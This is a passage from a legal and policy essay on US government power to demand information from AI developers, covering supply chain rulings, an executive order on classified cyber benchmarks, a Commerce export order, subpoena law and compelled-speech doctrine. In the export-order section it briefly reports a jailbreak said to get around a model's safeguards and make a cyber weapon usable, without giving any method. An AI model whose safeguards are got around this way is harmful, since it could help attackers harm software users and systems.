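The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed mainly about the words "otherwise manipulate", which act as a catch-all after "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting,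 read the whole list as describing deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could count as a risk for enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considered too restrictive.

Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better. However, Congress used "any person" in section 4713 instead of the older statute's "an adversary", and the broader wording gives the majority some support. If judges can read an open-ended phrase this broadly even when it follows words like "sabotage", a developer cannot assume they will read the 2024 clause narrowly.

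Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, made a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is weaker as a reason to call the company a security risk. It also concerns the government as a customer, so officials who compel answers from a company that sells them nothing would need a different justification.

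The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

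### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns one kind of danger, the ability of AI models to carry out or assist cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, tells officials to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

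The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A separate article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

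Testing suits an official who wants to know about unreleased models, because it measures what a model can do instead of predicting it. If Larkfield finishes its spring model and lets the NSA test it, neither side has to rely on the company's earlier estimate that the model had a 5 percent chance of finding software flaws unaided. The test would come too late to warn anyone before training, but still before release.

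Secrecy has some justification too, because a published test would reveal to hostile governments which abilities worry American officials, and developers could train their models to pass it. But Larkfield could not determine for itself whether its model was covered, and the order has officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". This causes no fair notice problem while participation is truly voluntary, because companies have no binding rule to break. If the government punished companies for releasing covered models without review, *Fox* would become a serious obstacle.

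The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, and that the answers the government collects could attract attackers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download.

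### The June export order

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort users by nationality, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

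The letter relied on an export control law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

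The department did not publish its reasons. The fullest account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

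Officials had good reason to act quickly if Sacks was right, but if Anthropic was right, they had no clear reason to restrict its models and leave comparable ones alone. The public could not tell which account was accurate because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it had applied.

Lawyers also questioned whether the department had the power to issue the order. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, yet applied to people from every country. The letter did not explain what the military intelligence use was.

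A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who asks Claude a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. The department's best reply is that some answers are controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to develop a cyberattack tool. That might support restrictions on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

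Anthropic could also object under *Ralls* because it lost the ability to sell two products. The government could answer that the danger was urgent and that, according to Sacks, the company already knew about the jailbreak. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 export control statute from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agency actions, so a company would mostly have to argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

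The department eased the order two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the department had acted against only one company, without published criteria or notice. It described the result as the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. This slightly overstates the case, because one emergency order is not a standing preclearance system. But the order gave every other developer a reason to take the government's next request seriously.

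### When a voluntary request becomes compulsory

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting the Commerce Department test their major new models before and after release, under agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this arrangement to new regulation, many other leading developers later joined.

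In 2024, a developer could decline such a request without much fear of losing a product. Refusing a request for early access looks more dangerous today, even if the wording is the same. CAISI belongs to the department that sent the June export letter, and developers know that this department has made a company withdraw two models within hours.

OpenAI soon faced a similar choice. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank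 that criticizes the administration, and it infers OpenAI's motives from the timing. Still, a company that waits for the government's approval to release a product is acting as if it needs a license.

The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but has not made its terms public, so outsiders cannot check what developers have agreed to or what happens if they refuse.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of banks and insurers, urged them to reconsider their ties with gun rights groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with such groups.

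The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten those others to punish or suppress the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The NRA's victory had limited practical value because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages, as the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

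OpenAI could point to some of the same features. The government had power over it and had just used that power against a rival, and Altman did not welcome the request. But nobody has published an explicit threat, and there is no sign that officials wanted to suppress OpenAI's opinions. *Vullo* would help a developer more if officials had linked a request to the developer's public criticism of the government.

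Where speech is not at stake, a developer would have to argue that officials had in effect issued an order without legal authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave this argument some support. Hegseth had announced on social media that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, and the government later argued that the post had no legal effect. Judge Lin treated it as a final decision that she could review, because Hegseth had told companies to act immediately and implied that they would otherwise lose military work. A polite request for early access is much less definite, and a developer that values good relations with the government will probably comply instead of suing.

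### Writing a usable criterion

Officials need some way to ask about dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. A statute could give them one without relying on an undefined phrase:

The Director may ask a developer whether a model can give substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, find and exploit flaws in widely used software without human help, or evade its developer's control. The Director may also ask whether anyone has stolen or tried to steal the model's weights. The Director may add a risk to this list by publishing a description of it and the reasons for adding it. Each request must identify the risk and explain in writing why the government needs the information. The developer may ask an official who took no part in the request to narrow it, and may then ask a court to do so.

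Larkfield would have to answer the questions about pathogens and attempted theft, but not those about office jobs or the Army's contract terms. The list matters more than the procedures that accompany it. Section 4713 already requires a written determination by the head of an agency, a finding that less intrusive measures are unavailable, and a chance for the company to respond. It also allows review in the D.C. Circuit. Despite these safeguards, two judges treated an openly stated contract term as a supply chain risk, because the definition was broad enough to include it.

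Naming a decision-maker makes it harder for several agencies to press a company at once without any of them taking responsibility. Executive Order 14409 does this well by giving the decision to the NSA's director. The official who assesses a risk should not also negotiate with the company. At the Pentagon, the same under secretary wrote the memo on Anthropic and negotiated with the company over the contract, although the department's rules assigned the assessment to a different official.

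Written reasons would have been especially useful in June. The department could have described the jailbreak in general terms, explained why it considered Anthropic's models more dangerous than others, and stated what would end the restriction. If some reasons are classified, the company could receive an unclassified summary and a judge could read the rest in private. The same approach would work for secret benchmarks. The government could publish the kind of ability it tests for, keep the test classified, and tell each developer its own result.

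Review is useful only if it is quick. The June restrictions lasted 19 days, while Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's decision on its exclusion. A judge could be required to rule on a disputed question within two weeks. The judge could defer to the Director's view of how dangerous an ability was, as *Egan* suggests, and still decide whether the question concerned a listed risk.

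The Director's power to add risks keeps the list current. Suppose testers at another company find that its model can impersonate military officers well enough to change real orders. The Director could publish this as a new risk on Monday and question Larkfield about it on Tuesday. Larkfield would have to answer, and every other developer would know it could be asked the same question.

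## How US courts test the breadth and purpose of a demand

A developer that thinks a demand is too broad can negotiate with the agency, formally petition it, refuse and wait for the agency to go to court, or sue first. In court, the developer can object to the demand's breadth or its purpose. Objections to breadth often lead to a shorter list of documents, while objections to purpose usually fail but can stop the whole demand when they succeed.

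### Ways to contest a demand

If the FTC sends Larkfield a civil investigative demand, Larkfield's lawyers must first talk to the agency's staff, because the FTC does not consider petitions from companies that skip this step. Staff often agree to accept files from fewer employees or a shorter period, since they would rather have useful documents soon than win a lawsuit next year. But these talks may not end the dispute, even if the company hands over a lot. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions, and staff still asked for more, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

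If the talks fail, Larkfield can petition the FTC's commissioners to limit the demand or cancel ("quash") it. Larkfield normally has 20 days from receiving the demand to file, or until the deadline for answering if that is sooner. Filing on time suspends the deadline for the parts the petition challenges. The commissioners are hardly neutral, though, because they are reviewing their own agency's demand. When the American Academy of Pediatrics petitioned against a demand from January 2026, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the petition in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The FTC also publishes petitions, so Larkfield's customers and rivals would learn about the investigation.

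A company that skips the petition still risks having a judge refuse to hear its objections. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court expected companies to make reasonable efforts to get better terms from the agency before asking a court to find a demand excessive.

Larkfield could also refuse to answer and wait for the FTC to go to court. The FTC cannot punish a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand unless a federal judge first orders the company to comply, and Larkfield could present its objections to that judge. Waiting has few consequences at first, but the agency decides when to go to court, and Larkfield must preserve every relevant document in the meantime. Waiting is riskier if the demand is made under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows daily penalties, or the Defense Production Act, which allows criminal ones.

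Judges usually dismiss a company's challenge to a demand if the agency has not yet tried to enforce it. The Supreme Court adopted this rule for the FTC in 1927, reasoning that a company suffers no harm until the agency acts. Some statutes allow an earlier challenge, and courts have made an exception for demands that are already suppressing speech.

A company that sues first to block a demand and wins may still end up worse off. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health, a medical association, persuaded a judge in Washington to block an FTC demand. The FTC then withdrew the demand and pursued an enforcement action in Texas. When the association asked the Washington judge to halt the Texas case, the FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) accused the association of "brazen gamesmanship". An injunction against a demand does not ordinarily stop an agency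 from suing over the conduct it was investigating.

### The Fourth Amendment test

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a building, but officials can demand a company's documents without a warrant or probable cause. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to give a Labor Department official records that would show whether it was obeying federal wage law, arguing that the law did not cover it. The Supreme Court held that the official did not have to prove that the law applied before demanding the records, since they would help settle that question.

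The same reasoning would apply to an AI law with a compute threshold. If the law gave enforcement officials subpoena power, Larkfield could not withhold its training log by arguing that nobody had yet proved the model exceeded 10^26 operations.

*Morton Salt* stated the test that courts still use. The FTC had ordered salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were still obeying an order against price-fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the demand and set three conditions for such inquiries:

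- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant

Officials can investigate a company without suspecting anyone, just to check that it is obeying the law. But the Supreme Court has accepted that a demand can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the subject of the inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power.

The tax case *United States v. Powell* (1964) added two conditions that courts now apply to some other agencies' subpoenas. JD Supra's *Federal Courts Push Back* explains that the government must not already have the information and must have followed the required procedures. Courts can also refuse to enforce a subpoena issued in bad faith.

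Judges give the government wide latitude when they apply these tests. The company has to show that a demand is unreasonable, and its costs rarely matter unless answering would seriously disrupt normal business. Judges also measure relevance against the purpose the agency states, which gives officials a reason to describe that purpose broadly.

Courts can refuse to enforce a demand if the agency describes its purpose too vaguely. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to an organization that accredits for-profit colleges. The bureau had said only that it was looking for unlawful acts in connection with accrediting such colleges, which was too vague for the judges to assess whether the information it wanted was relevant. The bureau's statute required it to state the nature of the conduct under investigation, and the FTC Act has a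 similar requirement. An FTC demand about "unlawful practices relating to advanced AI" could fail for the same reason.

A company must also have a chance to object before the government punishes it for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect a hotel's guest register on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The justices held, five to four, that the hotelkeeper must first be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the request, though the review does not have to happen in every case.

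A law that let inspectors walk into Larkfield and copy its test logs on the spot, with a fine for refusing, would seem to have the same defect. The government might answer that AI development belongs with the few "closely regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining, in which warrantless inspections are sometimes lawful. The Court kept hotels out of that group partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. That reason would be harder to apply to a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen. But AI developers have no long history of close regulation, and the Court has treated the closely regulated category as a narrow exception.

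### Three demands to Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield advertises that its tests found no serious hacking ability in Lark 2, the model it sells. The FTC says it is investigating whether this claim deceived customers. The investigation is within the FTC's authority, so in a dispute the court would mainly have to decide whether each demand is definite and relevant.

| What the FTC demands | Probable result | Wording a court would probably enforce |
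|---|---|---|
| All red-team results for Lark 2 from before its release | Enforced | The same |
| All internal messages about safety since January 2024 | Narrowed | Messages about Lark 2's hacking tests or the advertisement, from 12 named employees in the six months before release |
| Every document about future models | Refused, or cut to a small part | The parts of any plan or forecast for a later model that describe what Lark 2 can do |

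The demand for red-team results covers one model and one kind of record, and it has an end date, so Larkfield's staff would know which files to collect. The results bear directly on whether the advertisement was true. Tests for other dangers, such as help with pathogens, are less relevant, and Larkfield might persuade the agency's staff to leave those out. Larkfield could not withhold the hacking results merely because they are embarrassing or commercially valuable, though it could ask the agency to keep them confidential.

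"Safety" is much less definite. It could cover a researcher's worries about a model escaping, a complaint about offensive answers, or a reminder to test the fire alarms. It could also cover a large number of messages. If 400 employees each send 50 messages a day, 250 days a year, they send 10 million in two years. If 5 percent of these mention safety, a lawyer who reads 50 an hour would need 10,000 hours to review the resulting 500,000 messages, or about five years of full-time work.

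Larkfield would be unwise to rely on that number alone, because a judge may think that a company spending billions of dollars on AI can afford five lawyers for a year. The better argument is that most of these messages have nothing to do with an advertisement about Lark 2. The narrower wording would cover about 75,000 messages, sent by 12 employees over 125 working days. Even if a fifth of them matched the search terms, a lawyer could read those 15,000 messages in 300 hours.

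The demand about future models fails more badly. It would cover research notes, job advertisements, electricity contracts and a slide about names for Lark 3. Few of these documents could show whether Larkfield told the truth about Lark 2. But if a forecast for Lark 3 includes evidence that Lark 2 already finds software flaws unaided, the FTC has a good reason to read that passage.

The result would be different if the Commerce Department were studying the AI industry's capacity for national defense. Approved plans for training runs would then be relevant, and a court would probably uphold a request for them. The Fourth Amendment test does not exempt plans or forecasts, so an agency with authority over the subject can usually get written ones by describing them precisely.

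### Self-incrimination

Larkfield cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they might show it committed a crime. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations do not have this protection.

*Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule to the person who keeps a company's records. A grand jury had subpoenaed the records of two small companies that Randy Braswell owned and ran. He argued that handing them over would amount to testifying against himself, because it would confirm that the records existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury he had handed them over.

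Suppose Larkfield's head of testing altered a hacking result before Lark 2's release and also keeps the test logs. She must produce the logs on the company's behalf. Prosecutors can use the logs' contents against her and can tell a jury that the logs came from Larkfield, but not that she handed them over. She can still refuse to answer questions if her answers might incriminate her. If the agency has sent Larkfield written questions, the company must then find someone else who can answer for it.

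Larkfield still has its own attorney-client privilege, which lets it withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that seek or give legal advice. It cannot protect an ordinary safety discussion merely by copying in a lawyer.

### Media Matters and the FTC

The Supreme Court's test for breadth does little to address officials' motives. Chan, Bonomo and Butze explain in *Mass. Ruling May Pave New Avenue To Target Subpoenas* (2025) that courts have traditionally judged a subpoena by the purposes of the statute behind it, without looking for other evidence. Courts have also enforced subpoenas with an improper purpose if they had a legitimate one too.

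The First Amendment also bars officials from using a demand to punish protected speech. A company that alleges such retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the officials' response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response.

In early rulings, federal courts blocked two states' demands for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the news media, because the demands were probably retaliation for its reporting. In November 2023 the group had reported that advertisements on the social network X appeared beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri soon sent their demands.

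In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters its own demand, a 16-page document covering 20 categories. It asked for the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources, and its communications with other organizations. The agency did not say which violation it was investigating, although the law requires it to. Media Matters sued in June, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, federal courts almost never block an administrative subpoena before the agency has tried to enforce it.

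In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the district judge's order while the FTC appealed. The majority accepted that Media Matters could sue before the FTC went to court to enforce its demand, because it had evidence of present harm. Other groups had stopped communicating with it, and its editors had held back from some reporting on the FTC. If Media Matters had been required to wait, the FTC could have continued this harm indefinitely by never going to court.

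The majority based its view of motive on several undisputed facts taken together. Two years of lawsuits and official demands had followed the article. While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had spoken of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts, and he then hired three people who had publicly disparaged Media Matters. The demand was very broad, covered editorial decisions, and cited no specific violation.

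Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, gave a more ordinary explanation. The FTC had sent 17 demands in an investigation of whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts. The article was a year and a half old, and no FTC decision-maker had mentioned Media Matters by name before the investigation. His account is plausible, and the majority said the FTC might still prove it would have sent the demand anyway. But the FTC had not shown that its other 16 demands were equally broad, which would have been the most useful evidence on this point.

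The courts never reached a final decision. *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that appeals judges treated the agency's lawyer harshly at a hearing on April 13, 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand, saying a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. It withdrew its demand to NewsGuard the same day. In May, Media Matters dropped its suit and announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. The group got what it wanted after almost a year, but other companies can cite only preliminary rulings from a case the D.C. Circuit described as unusual.

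### First Choice and early access to federal court

The Supreme Court has since made it easier to challenge some demands early. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's attorney general suspected it of misleading clients and donors and demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of some donors. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts held that it had sued too soon because no judge had yet ordered it to comply.

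On April 29, 2026, all nine justices held that First Choice had enough of an injury to sue. According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, they reasoned that people may stop donating as soon as officials demand their names, even if the officials promise confidentiality. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the lower court. The justices had decided when First Choice could bring its claim, not whether the attorney general's demand was lawful.

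The ruling is narrower than it may appear. According to the law firm Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, it depends on a civil rights statute for suits against state officials and on the right to associate with others. It would therefore help an AI developer more against a state attorney general than against the FTC. Courts have yet to decide how to treat claims about other rights, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm.

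Larkfield has customers, not donors, and a demand for Lark 2's test results would not normally discourage anyone from associating with it. The case would fit much better if California demanded the names of outside researchers who had worked with Larkfield's staff on an open letter opposing a state AI bill, because some of them might withdraw from the next letter as soon as they heard about the demand.

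### Policy hostility is not enough

A later ruling makes motive harder to prove on the West Coast, where many AI developers have their headquarters. In 2025 the Justice Department subpoenaed QueerDoc, an online clinic that treats transgender patients, including minors. The department said it was investigating possible violations of drug-labeling law. The attorney general had announced a goal of ending such care for minors, and a district judge concluded that this was the subpoena's real purpose and quashed it.

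In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the district judge 2–1. Judge Carlos Bea's majority opinion, *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (Bea, 2026), held that officials' public opposition to a practice does not prove they acted in bad faith when they investigated someone who engages in it. Presidents may choose law enforcement priorities that match their policies. Judge Richard Paez, dissenting, thought there was ample evidence of bad faith. The majority sent the case back for the district judge to consider whether the subpoena was too broad, so QueerDoc may still get it narrowed.

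Other judges have been more willing to infer bad faith. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Stops 'Bad Faith' DOJ Probe of Hospital's Gender Care* (2025) reported that a judge in Boston blocked a similar subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital in September 2025, finding it "motivated only by bad faith". But QueerDoc was the first of these subpoena cases decided by an appeals court, according to ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026).

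*QueerDoc* concerned the purpose of an investigation, while *Media Matters* concerned punishment for speech, so the decisions do not directly conflict. A president may tell officials to investigate AI companies more aggressively, but officials may not single out one company because its chief executive criticized the president.

### When a developer criticizes the government

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive publishes an essay attacking the administration's AI policy, and an FTC demand arrives ten days later. The timing is suspicious but proves little by itself. Larkfield would have a much stronger case if an FTC commissioner had posted that the company would regret the essay, if the FTC had demanded drafts of the essay and the names of journalists who had seen them, and if rivals with similar safety records had received nothing. Larkfield would also need evidence of harm, such as testimony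 from employees who had stopped speaking publicly.

The case would be weaker if Lark 2 had broken into a hospital's computers that month. The FTC could then argue that it would have sent the demand regardless of what the chief executive wrote. That defense can succeed even if some officials welcomed the chance to punish the company.

The demands the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 look more like this weaker case. Anthropic had publicly fought the government over being designated a supply chain risk. But the FTC questioned both companies soon after they disclosed serious security incidents, and it asked about marketing, privacy and safeguards. Retaliation is still possible, but a judge would want considerably more evidence of it before blocking the demands.

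A developer in this position should normally object to the demand's breadth as well as its motive. Even if Larkfield could not prove why the FTC wanted the drafts of an essay, it might still persuade a judge that the drafts are irrelevant to whether Lark 2's advertisement was true.

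## Whether required reports and forecasts are compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, so it can protect Larkfield even if the officials questioning it don't want to punish anyone. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. A law requiring a company to write "we consider the risk of catastrophe low" can face a similar objection, because the company may doubt that statement or prefer to keep it private.

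The compelled-speech objection cannot always succeed, because the law routinely requires businesses to make statements, such as those on food labels and tax returns. Judges assess a requirement under one of three tests, and the choice of test decides most cases.

### Strict, intermediate and lenient review

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests roughly as follows:

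| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Either side can win |
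| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. Judges disagree about how much further the category extends. The disagreement matters for AI safety reports because a report outside the category faces strict scrutiny.

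The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him because the advertisement did not mention that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require this disclosure, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own services. A minority of judges would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

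The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). The case concerned a California law on centers that counsel pregnant women and generally oppose abortion. The law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, because it described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centers had to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no license. That statement was true and concerned the centers themselves, but the Court found the requirement unjustified and unduly burdensome. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

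Courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the judges said the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Later rulings struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a statement controversial, *Zauderer* will rarely protect a law that requires statements about catastrophic AI risk.

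### Content moderation and harm to children

Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 concern reports that resemble AI safety reports in form. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to send the attorney general two reports a year, which would be made public. Platforms had to explain whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they had dealt with such posts.

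The judges held that these parts of the report were not commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny. A platform would have had to describe its decisions in the state's categories, which covered what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". But the judges suggested that a state could require a platform to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. California later agreed not to enforce the provisions the court had found unlawful.

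*NetChoice v. Bonta* is closer to AI safety because it concerned companies' assessments of risks from their own products. A California law required companies to write an assessment before launching an online service that children were likely to use. They had to identify ways the service might harm children, including by showing them harmful content, and plan how to reduce those risks. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued.

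The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on which content was harmful and, in effect, to censor that content for the state. The judges objected to making companies assess the risk of children seeing disfavored speech, but said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Government lawyers defending an AI law will probably rely heavily on that remark, although it was not necessary to the decision and so does not bind later courts.

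### California's climate disclosure laws

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261, in the closest case so far to a dispute over AI forecasts. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 253. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

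SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three categories of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity and other energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from its suppliers, customers and other outsiders. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks.

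The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. A divided court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but found that the Scope 3 requirements and SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment.

The judges treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing the reports to "product warnings in capital markets". The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was available, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report them. A state defending an AI reporting law would benefit from similar evidence that reporting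 makes developers safer, but SB 53's first year has produced little.

Scope 3 emissions reports cover the conduct of parties outside the reporting company, so the judges did not treat the reports as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to collect data from those parties or rely on industry averages, and neither method seemed accurate enough to the court.

SB 261 failed partly because of the forecasts it required. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their business plans. The court concluded that the law compelled value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state.

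The judges mentioned prediction, political controversy and the state's framework together, so a later court could decide that prediction alone was enough to trigger strict scrutiny, which would then apply to almost any compulsory forecast. The court could instead decide that controversy was also necessary, in which case a forecast of how well a model will find software flaws might be reviewed under a less demanding standard.

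The ruling also shows how strict scrutiny can make a mild law harder to defend. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges said California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a court could reject a duty to report AI dangers because the state could have restricted dangerous models instead, even though most developers would dislike restrictions more than reporting.

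The lower court must still decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3, and if it cannot, the requirements that survived may be blocked too. An AI law that requires both test results and forecasts should therefore put the forecast requirement in a separate provision and state that the rest of the law remains in force if a court blocks that provision.

### xAI and the training-data law

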